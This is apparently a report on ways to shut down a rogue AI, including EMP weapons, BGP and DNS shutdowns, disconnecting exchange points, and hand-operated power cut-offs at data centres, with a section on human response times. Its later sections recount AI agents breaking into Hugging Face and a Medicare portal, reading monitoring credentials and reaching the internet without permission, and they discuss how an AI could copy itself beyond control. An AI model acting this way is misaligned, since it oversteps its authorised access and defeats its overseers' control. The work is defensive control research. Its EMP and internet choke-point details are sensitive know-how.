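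Non-nuclear pulse weapons are more plausible than skeptics suggest. In a study of threats to the US electricity grid, Idaho National Laboratory treats them as a possible source of the same kind of fast pulse that a nuclear explosion produces. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) describes how a criminal could use a powerful radio-frequency generator and an antenna to knock out security equipment during a robbery. But disrupting an alarm at close range is much easier than destroying thousands of servers inside a large building, and nobody has published a design for an emitter that would reliably destroy the servers.

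Emitters also have limited range. Far from an emitter, the field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a field of 50,000 volts per metre (V/m) at 10 metres would fall to 500 V/m at one kilometre. If, for illustration, an emitter could disable computers up to one kilometre away, covering the contiguous United States, about 8 million square kilometres, would take more than 2.5 million emitters. Placing one at each of the 500 data centres in the test case would be far more manageable, but the custodians there already have a handle that does less damage. An emitter would help mainly if they could not get into the building.

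### How a pulse damages electronics

A nuclear explosion in space can produce a pulse over a far wider area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), is the most detailed assessment of using one against AI. Vermeer is the physical scientist who called a kill switch for a single building potentially trivial. He takes much of his physics from Savage and colleagues, who studied the danger such a pulse would pose to the grid.

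The weapon gives off a brief flash of gamma rays, which carry only about 0.1% of its energy. The rays that travel downwards knock electrons out of air molecules, mostly 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, where the atmosphere thickens. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths in the same direction. They form an electric current across a huge layer of air, which acts like a transmitting antenna and sends a pulse towards the ground. The pulse often peaks within a few nanoseconds and ends after about a microsecond. Specialists call it E1 to distinguish it from the weaker, slower pulses that follow, E2 and E3.

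A bigger bomb produces a stronger E1 pulse only up to a point, because high-energy X-rays and gamma rays make the air more conductive, which limits the field's strength. Vermeer uses a standard peak of 50,000 V/m and notes that the field levels off around there once the weapon exceeds a certain size. An attacker who wanted strong fields over more territory would need more explosions rather than larger ones.

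The pulse does its damage mainly through wires and other conductors, which act as receiving antennas. For a short conductor lined up with the field, the induced voltage *V* is roughly the field strength *E* multiplied by the length *L*:

*V* ≈ *E* × *L*

At 50,000 V/m, a conductor one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Lower voltages may only disrupt a device until someone restarts it. Longer wires generally collect more energy, but multiplying field strength by length no longer gives the voltage, which also depends on the wire's direction, its height above the ground and what it connects to.

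Buildings weaken the field considerably. In Vermeer's example, a building with metal siding and no windows provides 20 decibels of shielding, a tenfold reduction, so the one-centimetre conductor would pick up about 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry shield less, but still noticeably. Many electronic devices also have protection against static electricity, though how much it helps is hard to predict, and surge protectors can limit what arrives through the power lines. Large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings.

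Long wires are vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses, and voyantvoid, a forum user reading the paper, asks in *voyantvoid's shortform* whether attaching long cables to AI chips would make them easier to destroy with a pulse, as a cheaper and simpler alternative to building shutdown controls into the chips. The cables would probably have to run outside the building to escape its shielding, where they might also pick up surges from lightning. Anyone who wanted to protect the chips could cut the cables. The idea also requires access to the chips beforehand, and someone with that access could instead install an ordinary cut-off, which would work without a nuclear explosion.

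Equipment is also more vulnerable when it is switched on. Savage and colleagues explain that a pulse can trigger a fault that causes a running device's own power supply to damage it. Spare computers in a warehouse would therefore be more likely to survive than the servers running the AI. This would help people rebuild, but it would also help the AI if it had accomplices with spare machines and a copy of its weights.

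Nobody has tested any of this on modern infrastructure. The only direct experience comes from 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a few nuclear weapons at high altitude. The pulse from the American tests over the Pacific caused some damage and disruption in distant Hawaii. The Soviet tests, over a desert region, damaged communication lines, power-line insulators, diesel generators and radar systems. Electronics at the time consisted largely of vacuum tubes and bulky electromechanical relays, so Savage and colleagues expect a pulse to cause more trouble today. They also think most cars would probably keep running and that an electronic wristwatch is too small to be affected, contrary to the popular belief that every device would fail.

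### How many nuclear explosions it would take

A pulse reaches every point on the ground within sight of the explosion. If the Earth is a sphere of radius *R* and the weapon explodes at height *h*, the exposed area *A* is:

*A* = 2π*R*² × *h* / (*R* + *h*)

A nuclear explosion at a height of 75 kilometres exposes about 3 million square kilometres to its electromagnetic pulse, and one at 500 kilometres exposes more than 18 million, over twice the area of the contiguous United States. Most of the exposed area receives a weak pulse, so one or two explosions would not necessarily disable a continent's computers.

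Savage and colleagues calculated an example in which the explosion was 75 kilometres high and the average field across the exposed area was 10.4% of the maximum. If the maximum were 50,000 V/m, the average would be 5,200 V/m, and a metal-clad building would reduce this to about 520 V/m. A one-centimetre conductor inside would pick up roughly 5 volts, a hundredth of what it would pick up outdoors where the field is strongest. Raising the explosion spreads the pulse further but makes it weaker. The strongest fields generally require a height below 100 kilometres.

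Vermeer therefore counts only the area where the field exceeds 75% of its peak, which he puts at about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States at this strength would take 50 to 100 explosions (8 million square kilometres divided by 100,000 gives 80). For a worldwide attack, he supposes that 10% of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would have to receive a strong pulse, which would take about 150 explosions.

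These figures are rough. Vermeer derived the area per explosion from a diagram in the grid study, and his 10% is an invented example, not an estimate of where the computers are. The divisions also assume that the strongly affected areas fit together without overlapping. If the areas were circles, they would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which would raise the number of explosions by about 21%, from 80 to about 97 and from 150 to about 181. But fewer weapons would be needed if weaker fields did enough damage, which they might.

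The explosions could not all take place at once. Each one ionises the atmosphere, which then needs an unknown time to recover before another explosion can produce a full pulse there. An AI that survived the first explosions would have some warning of the rest.

Far fewer nuclear weapons are needed if people know where the AI is running. Vermeer assumes that a country with nuclear weapons could find enough of them to attack a limited set of targets, such as all of another nation's data centres. But in that case he prefers cutting the power to a group of data centres or a whole region, which causes less damage and is less likely to start a war. The nuclear option is therefore most useful when people do not know where the AI is, which is also when it requires the most weapons.

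### Four conditions for using a nuclear pulse

Vermeer concludes that a high-altitude pulse could be a workable response to a rogue AI only under four conditions. The pulse must do enough damage to equipment on the ground. There must be enough suitable weapons and means of delivering them. The attack must harm the AI's ability to pursue its goals more than it harms humanity's ability to survive. And it must be unlikely to provoke other nuclear powers into a massive counterattack.

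He considers the damage to equipment highly uncertain and sees no practical way to find out without setting off a pulse. The grid may be damaged more than the computers, because power lines are long and exposed while servers sit inside buildings. A blackout would still hinder an AI that depends on the grid, but large data centres have their own generators. Hospitals and water systems would also lose grid power, and some would run out of generator fuel before the data centres did.

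Experts disagree about how bad the blackout would be. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, found that damage to major substation equipment was unlikely to cause long-lasting nationwide blackouts, though a pulse could seriously disrupt transmission. The study left power plants, local distribution and the supply of gas and water for further research. In a review disputing the findings, the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a US military study group, objects that EPRI's tests gave much lower failure rates for protective relays, the devices that detect faults on power lines, and that its scenarios placed the explosions where they would not produce the strongest fields (EDTF, 2019). The US grid contains more than a million of these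 relays, so even a small difference in the failure rate would mean thousands more repairs.

Savage and colleagues expect the fast E1 pulse to ruin mostly small devices. Technicians could find and replace these, but doing so across a continent without reliable power or telephones would be very hard. The slower E3 pulse could destroy very large transformers, which might take years to repair. Vermeer considers a strategy that aims to use only E1 against the AI, and counts the effects of E3 mainly as collateral damage. But the same explosion produces both pulses, so people could not simply use one without the other.

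A pulse strong enough to cripple the AI would also damage the computers, communications and power supplies that people need to fight it. If the AI survived in shielded robots or restarted from a backup, it would face a much weaker opponent. Vermeer would accept such damage only if the AI threatened the existence of the US government or of humanity, and even then only with good reason to believe the AI would lose more. This test is demanding because people would have to judge the AI's reserves after losing control of it.

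The danger of retaliation is the strongest argument against this option. Other countries would see missiles launched and nuclear weapons exploding above their territory, and then their infrastructure would fail. To them, this would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks that even partner countries might respond in kind unless the United States had communicated with them and found a credible way to signal its purpose. There might not be time for that communication in an emergency, and a rogue AI that could forge messages or disrupt communications would make any explanation harder to believe.

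He judges it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. His caution seems right, because a failed nuclear pulse could leave people with both a blackout and a nuclear war. Uncertainty about whether a handle in a data centre would work is tolerable, since a mistake there would mean losing hours of computing.

High-powered microwave weapons would avoid the nuclear danger, but Vermeer leaves them out because, as he explains in a footnote, a cursory look suggested they would be difficult to scale up to global reach. He excludes physical strikes on power stations and computing sites for the same reason, and lists both as subjects for future work. This concern about scale does not rule out using microwaves against a single data centre. Custodians might use a microwave device from outside a building they could not enter, though the building's shielding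 would protect the servers from microwaves too, unless the waves got in through openings or cables.

### Stopping the internet through routing and names

Shutting down the internet is a less violent way to affect machines that people cannot find. According to Vox, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down all or large parts of the internet. Vermeer considers three methods, which people could combine: stopping networks from finding routes to one another, disabling the system that translates website names into addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet.

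The internet consists of about 200,000 separately managed networks, called autonomous systems. Their routers, the machines that forward traffic, use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to share which addresses each network can reach. When a network withdraws a route, routers elsewhere stop using it and look for another. A small group of backbone companies, the Tier 1 providers, can reach the entire internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. They could also block new routes and ignore withdrawals by neighbouring networks. In 2020, a fault that caused withdrawals to be ignored prolonged a major outage.

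To do this on its own, the US government would need to control companies based in many countries at the same time. No published list of Tier 1 providers exists, although one can guess the important ones from how many other networks depend on them. Monitoring systems might also treat a worldwide withdrawal as a fault and automatically reverse it.

A security extension called BGPSec offers a more central point of attack. It verifies routing information with cryptographic certificates that depend on five regional internet registries. Revoking the Tier 1 providers' certificates could cause other networks to reject those providers' routes. But this would affect only networks that use BGPSec, and few do. In a non-representative 2022 survey, only 15% of respondents had reviewed or tested an early version.

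The domain name system (DNS) is easier for the United States to control. It translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers need. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Each root server has many copies, nearly 2,000 in all. Disabling them would not stop the internet at once, because other servers store the answers temporarily. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

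An AI could easily get around a DNS shutdown by storing the addresses it needed in advance. People would lose access to websites while the AI continued to communicate. Vermeer calls the DNS option more tractable than controlling the routes, but he doubts that it would hold back a capable AI.

Removing routes would hinder an AI more, but it has a similar weakness. The cables and routers still work, so an AI that had taken over some of the routers might configure new paths between them. If a person unplugs a cable, no message can restore that connection. A hard-wired handle in a data centre has the same advantage over a software command.

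### Disconnecting the cables

Networks often meet at internet exchange points, which are buildings or groups of buildings where many companies connect their equipment. Vermeer cites the Internet Society's count of more than 1,500 active exchange points, while the database PeeringDB lists more than 1,000 that connect at least two networks. Submarine cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, reportedly carry over 99% of traffic between continents.

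Traffic is much more concentrated than one would expect from these numbers. A few exchange points, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share. According to a 2016 estimate, 50 to 70% of internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

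Yet he also concludes that disabling every exchange point in the world would probably slow global traffic without stopping it. Large companies own private links, including submarine cables, that bypass the public exchanges. Networks within a country would still work, and satellites would connect some places that had lost their cables. He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time to matter.

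A slower internet would hinder the AI more in sending large files than in sending short messages. Copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes 80 seconds over a fast link of 100 gigabits per second, but about 22 hours over a satellite connection of 100 megabits per second. Short instructions to an existing copy would take less than a second over either. Cutting the largest cables could therefore greatly delay the spread of a big model to new places, but it would do little to stop existing copies from coordinating.

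The work would also require many people. Vermeer describes thousands of people disconnecting many cables at hundreds of sites, with near-unanimous international agreement. If each of 1,500 exchange points had five custodians, like the data centres in the test case, the total would be 7,500, three times as many as the data centres need. Even this is probably too low, since a major exchange point can occupy several buildings. At five each, the 20 largest would need only about 100 custodians, so a partial disconnection is much easier to organise than a complete one.

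Vermeer calls disconnecting exchange points technically infeasible unless someone first restructures the internet to allow it. Installing cut-off devices in advance would be one way to do this. With a handle that cut both main and backup power to an exchange point's switching equipment, the custodians would not have to find and pull thousands of cables. The handle would not cut private links, so devices would also have to cover the main buildings where companies connect directly to each other.

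### What people could do by hand

The methods differ in how far a person on the spot could carry them out without a working network.

| Method | What people could do by hand | What would need working communications |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear pulse emitter | Fire it with a switch on the site | Automatic detection and firing across a network |
| High-altitude nuclear pulse | Take part in a launch, but not carry it out alone | Military orders, and messages to other governments |
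| Withdrawing internet routes | Switch off a provider's routers at each site | Changing many routers from a central office |
| Disabling the root name servers | Switch off the machines at each location | Sending a shutdown or false records to nearly 2,000 copies |
| Disconnecting exchange points | Unplug cables or cut all power to the equipment | Only the instruction to act |
| Disconnecting submarine cables | Unplug the equipment where the cable comes ashore | Only the instruction to act |

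Switching off a router by hand has much the same effect as withdrawing its routes. Neighbouring routers detect that it has stopped responding and soon direct traffic elsewhere. A company would have to send people to many sites to switch off its routers, whereas an engineer at a central office could issue the commands to withdraw routes in minutes. But the engineer relies on computers that a rogue AI might control, and may lose access to distant routers once the routes to them disappear. People at the sites would then have to switch off the remaining routers by hand.

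Even the fully manual methods depend on communications, because someone has to tell the custodians when to act. If those at the exchange points acted first, the custodians at data centres might never receive their instructions. They would need radios, telephones that did not depend on the internet, or a time agreed in advance. Cutting the internet contains the AI but does not remove it, and Vermeer points out that people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet. They would also have to deal with failures in systems such as those for finance, public safety and industrial control.

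Vermeer suggests using such measures in layers. Specialised AI programs would hunt for the rogue AI, an internet shutdown would limit its ability to spread, and a nuclear pulse would be used only if everything else failed. He thinks the hunting programs are relatively more likely to work than the other two measures, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control. Shutting down the internet too early would also hinder them, because they must travel over the same network as the AI.

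His pessimism about existing tools does not extend to every hand-operated device, because he chose methods that might have global reach and that the United States could use alone and at short notice. He deliberately excluded local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. He argues that governments that agreed on a plan before a crisis would have more options, including rapid local and national responses that do less collateral damage. Some such preparation has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants, playing senior US security officials, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise rehearsed the decision in Washington, but a plan for cutting the internet by hand would also need rehearsals at the exchange points, where the staff normally work to keep the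 connections open.

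## Whether the devices could reach every copy of an AI

A handle in a data centre affects only that building, unlike an electromagnetic pulse or an internet cut. The value of 500 handles therefore depends on how much of the world's AI hardware is in buildings that could be fitted with them, and on whether the AI has already spread elsewhere.

### Why large sites are easy to find

The argument that the devices could reach most copies of an AI starts with the chips it runs on. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that only a few firms can make advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. They need a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Ordinary processors are tens to thousands of times slower at AI work. Nvidia's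 H100, one of the most common AI chips in 2025, cost about $30,000 and uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city.

Sites of that size are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers search satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In one case, they knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits for the diesel generators often show how many there are and how much power each can supply, which would also help anyone designing a cut-off that has to disconnect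 them.

An underground data centre would still need supplies. The supplement gives the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a military bunker in Colorado whose diesel generators could probably power about 10,000 advanced chips. Running that many chips continuously would take roughly one tanker of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take 20 tankers a day.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, the total computing capacity of AI chips, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone held roughly a quarter. A government that wanted cut-off devices installed could start with these five companies, all of them American. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but a handle cuts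 the power to a hall regardless of who is renting the machines.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres that could together supply 15.7 gigawatts (GW) to their computing equipment. Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 MW, and the five largest sites accounted for 28% of the total. Most of the large sites were in the United States, including 15 in Texas.

Epoch AI estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If power is proportional to compute, the world's AI hardware needs about 34 GW, of which 18 GW is outside the 99 listed sites. The test case's remaining 401 devices would cover all of that hardware if it were housed in 401 sites averaging 46 MW each. The average would be 91 MW at the low end of the confidence interval and 10 MW at the high end. The invented figure of 500 devices is therefore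 plausible for the world's large sites.

But many sites are smaller than 100 MW, and these could add up to a significant amount of compute. Epoch is also most likely to miss them. Between September and early December, its list grew from 86 sites covering 44% of global compute to 99 sites covering 46%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The share rose by only two percentage points partly because total compute keeps growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a programme to install devices would have to keep up with construction. Epoch also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. Such a site might need several devices, each with its own custodians.

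### Hardware without a custodian

Large data centres are easy to see, but a trained model can run outside them. The supplement assumes that training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. A model with a trillion one-byte weights occupies only 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some room for the model's working data. With cooling and other overheads, the two servers would use about as much power as 18 American homes. Nobody could use satellite images to tell a room containing them from any other server room at a university, hospital or company.

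Some much larger installations are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch's researchers expect this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely, but for now their usual method doesn't work on it. Governments can probably find more sites than Epoch can, since they have their own satellites and can demand records from electricity companies.

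A significant minority of AI chips belongs to owners other than the big cloud companies, leading AI developers and Chinese firms, the main groups that Epoch AI tracks. Its estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. That sum would buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, though the true number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. People who obtained their chips illegally are unlikely to give custodians access to them.

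Whole countries might refuse the devices as well. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. That is still equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, enough to hold the weights of the trillion-weight model thousands of times over. If China stayed out of the scheme, an AI that reached one such site would have plenty of hardware to run on.

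A rogue AI might also use rented machines inside a data centre that does have a device. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so many other customers use these sites. Even the main tenants of a data centre are often secret, which would make it harder to tell which device to use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks by cloud companies, online financial services and freelancing websites, to make it harder for an AI to rent machines or earn money under a false identity. It also suggests publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with a rogue AI.

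Openly released models pose a different problem, because anyone can download their weights and nobody can recall the copies. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The gap seems somewhat longer in hacking. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at four to seven, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. AISI's estimate is based on GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the same model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true, because models are improving so quickly that a few months can make a large difference.

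The gap between closed and open models limits how long the devices could contain a dangerous ability. If a closed model became able to cause a catastrophe in January and the gap stayed between four and seven months, an open model with similar abilities would appear between May and August. Pulling the handles in September might stop one rogue AI, but anyone with two suitable servers outside the scheme could start another. Most people who download an open model would not want to let it go rogue, but with enough users, a few careless or malicious ones would be enough to cause it.

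Personal computers are less useful to a rogue AI than their number suggests. A home machine with a 16-gigabyte graphics card could hold less than 2% of the trillion-weight model. Sixty-three such machines could hold all of it, but they would have to exchange intermediate results over home internet connections for every piece of the answer, which would make the model very slow. Smaller models already run on a single home computer, and the hardware needed for a given level of ability is shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier. Computers that are too small to be useful to a rogue AI when people install the shutdown devices may become useful to one within a few years.

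### Whether the AI would have copies elsewhere

This hardware matters only if the AI could get onto it. AISI has tested models on the skills they would need to copy themselves to other machines, and their success rate in controlled tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in these simplified tests does not mean that a model could succeed under real conditions, where it would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

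A real escape would take several steps, which makes it much harder than a test score of 60% suggests. If it took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed about 8% of the time. With a 90% chance at each step, it would succeed 59% of the time. An AI that went undetected could also try again. Progress has continued since those tests, and in April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer showed that an agent can get past real defences, although breaking into a company is different from setting up a lasting copy.

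The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, has considered what governments could do if copies did spread. Its technical governance team wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The team believes that the present course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction and wants a worldwide halt, so it has a strong reason to look for a shutdown method that works.

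*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* expresses doubt about shutting down an AI that has spread widely. In its optimistic case, the AI has reached only a few data centres and investigators locate them easily, for example from the internet addresses it uses. Tools that recognise AI-written text might also help. If the AI has spread to personal computers, the paper calls it unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible. It suggests further research into switching off parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic pulses, and cyber weapons that could reach machines almost everywhere.

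The same paper rates how ready various measures are for use. Tracking shipments of new chips and inspecting data centres both rate "high", meaning that no technological obstacle remains. Locating chips through built-in features rates "low", as do monitoring or restricting consumer computers and making models that run only on particular hardware. The last of these would help the custodians more than almost anything else, because a stolen copy would be useless outside the sites they guard. Governments could begin mapping the large data centres now, but they lack the tools to deal with a model that has left those centres. The ratings don't account for politics. Limiting the release of open models also rates "high", although several countries would have to agree to do it.

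*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how much proliferation, meaning the spread of powerful AI to many people and organisations, would make its "Off Switch" infeasible. It gives no answer, but it suggests a possible rule for deciding which models should stay closed: a developer should not release a model if the world could no longer carry out an Off Switch once that model had spread. The rule is sensible, but nobody can apply it without first answering the question about proliferation.

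The limit on proliferation is probably low for hand-operated devices. They can't guarantee a shutdown once even one working copy of a dangerous model is on hardware that has no custodian and someone, or the AI itself, will keep it running. MIRI's Off Switch could still work after more proliferation because it would also include laws, inspections and controls on chips. Another question in the agenda is how many AI chips governments could not quickly locate. The location of about half of the world's AI compute is not publicly known, judging by Epoch's list.

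### How reliable 500 devices would have to be

Suppose that all 500 sites that matter have joined the scheme and have a device, and that each site has a chance *p* of shutting down after the order, independently of the others. On average, 500 × (1 − *p*) sites stay on, and the chance that all 500 shut down is *p*⁵⁰⁰.

| Chance that each site goes dark | Average number of sites left on | Chance that all 500 go dark |
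|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |

If 500 sites each had a device that worked 99% of the time, a complete shutdown would almost never happen. In about 96% of attempts, between one and nine sites would stay on. To have a 90% chance of complete success, each site could fail at most about once in 4,700 attempts. Even if all 500 sites carried out a full test every year, they would need more than nine years to make that many attempts. The failure rate also has to include cases where the equipment works but the order never arrives or the custodians decide not to obey it.

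*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether data centres have several independent methods of shutting down. If each site had two, each working 99% of the time, both would fail only once in 10,000 attempts, and the chance of shutting down all 500 sites would rise from 0.7% to 95%. A fault shared by both methods would undo much of this benefit, as with the paired breakers inside a site. If one site in 1,000 had such a fault, the chance would fall to 58%.

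Real failures would not be independent across sites either. If there were a 1% chance that all 500 devices shared a manufacturing defect, and they otherwise all worked perfectly, an average of five sites would still stay on per attempt, but the chance of a complete shutdown would be 99%. If the devices were flawless but a government with 50 sites on its territory forbade its custodians to act, the chance would be zero. A single refusal therefore does more harm to a plan that needs every site than a slightly unreliable breaker does. The 0.7% figure shows how little room for error such a plan has, but it is not a forecast.

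### When a partial shutdown is enough

Many emergencies would not require every site to go dark. Let *c* be the share of the world's AI compute that is in sites with a device, and suppose that these sites are of equal size. The share of compute left running is then:

*f* = 1 − *c* × *p*

If the devices work 99% of the time and cover all of the world's AI compute, 1% of it stays on. If they cover 90%, about 11% stays on, and even perfect devices would leave 10%. If they cover only the 46% on Epoch's list, more than half stays on. Once the devices are reasonably dependable, adding sites helps much more than improving the breakers.

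Even if a shutdown missed only a small share of the world's AI compute, a lot of hardware would still be running. Epoch AI estimates that Google has a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of about 20 million. One per cent of that is 200,000, roughly twice what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2023. Eleven per cent is 2.2 million, more than the 1.7 million OpenAI had in 2025, when it served about a billion users with roughly half of its compute and used the rest for research. A rogue AI could not easily take over all the remaining machines, because they would belong to many owners who were using them for other things, but if 11% were left running, it would still have places to run.

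Partial shutdown works best while the AI still depends on a few known sites. A developer that saw alarming behaviour during training could stop the run by cutting power to the halls involved, since training needs many thousands of chips working together. Unless Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical agent had copied itself out of its shared data centre, pulling one handle would also stop it, and the other 499 handles could stay untouched.

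Shutting down most of the hardware can also be enough when the harm depends on the amount of computing. An AI that attacks thousands of organisations at once needs to run many agents. With 1% of its hardware left, it could run only about a hundredth as many, or run them far more slowly, and defenders might be able to keep up. If the largest remaining group of linked chips were too small to hold the model's weights, the AI could barely run.

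How much time this buys depends on how quickly the AI can recover. Suppose it doubles the hardware under its control every *d* days. If a shutdown leaves it with a fraction *f* of what it had, the time *t* it needs to get back to its earlier size is:

*t* = *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

A shutdown that leaves 1% of an AI's copies running sets it back by about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes a month, people gain more than six months. If each takes a day, they gain less than a week. Leaving 0.1% instead of 1% adds only another 3.3 doublings, so a more thorough shutdown makes little difference against an AI that recovers quickly, unless it removes every copy and leaves nothing to regrow.

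These doubling times are invented, and steady growth is also an assumption. Defenders could slow the AI's recovery by repairing the security holes it exploits and by checking the identity of anyone renting machines. Owners could accidentally speed it up by restarting their data centres before anyone had cleaned the drives, which might let the AI regain most of its hardware in a day.

A single surviving copy would do the most to defeat the shutdown if the AI's plan needed little computing. A copy on two servers could still send instructions to human accomplices or use passwords it had stolen earlier. Even if no copy survived, investigators would have to decide when to restart the 500 sites without knowing whether the AI was gone. They can confirm that a data centre has no power, but they cannot search every server room in the world.

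The time gained is useful only if people have something to do with it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* outlines a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. They first deal with the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips to stop anyone from building more dangerous AI. The MIRI team hopes this monitoring could exclude home computers, unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread or dangerous AI needed very little hardware.

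## How the devices depend on people to use them

A cut-off device does nothing until someone operates it, and the custodian at the handle is only the last of several people who have to act. Someone must notice that an AI system is misbehaving and work out whether the trouble is serious enough for a shutdown. The custodians then have to receive a warning, agree to act on it, get to the device and operate it. The total delay *T* is the sum of these steps:

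*T* = *t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(warn) + *t*(agree) + *t*(reach) + *t*(operate)

A shutdown can contain the AI only if *T* is shorter than the time the AI needs to put a working copy on hardware that no custodian guards. If the AI already has a fast link out of the building, it could send the copy in little more than a minute, and no group of people could complete six steps that quickly. If it must first break through several defences, it may need days or weeks. Custodians on site could reach and operate their device within minutes, so the outcome depends mostly on the earlier steps.

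### How long people took in 2026

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the agents were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill. They got onto the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

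At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about odd activity in its internal systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, and on 20 July they found evidence that their own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The shutdown began 11 days and 17½ hours after the agents first accessed the internet, and 98% of that time passed before the alert.

A custodian with a hand-operated shutdown device could have stopped the agents at most five and a half hours sooner. Those hours mattered because, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, between the alert and the response. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

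Some people had noticed signs of trouble much earlier. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same hacking test, but the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. The delay was therefore partly a failure to recognize the problem, and even with a perfect device, a custodian in June would have had no order to use it. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or terminate an AI's activity.

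The shutdown also took longer than staff first reported. By 23 July they said they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version still in light use. Custodians at 500 sites would depend on similar records to know which machines to shut down.

In Australia the delays were much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June, which was already early morning on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after the break-in,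 after reviewing billions of past runs.

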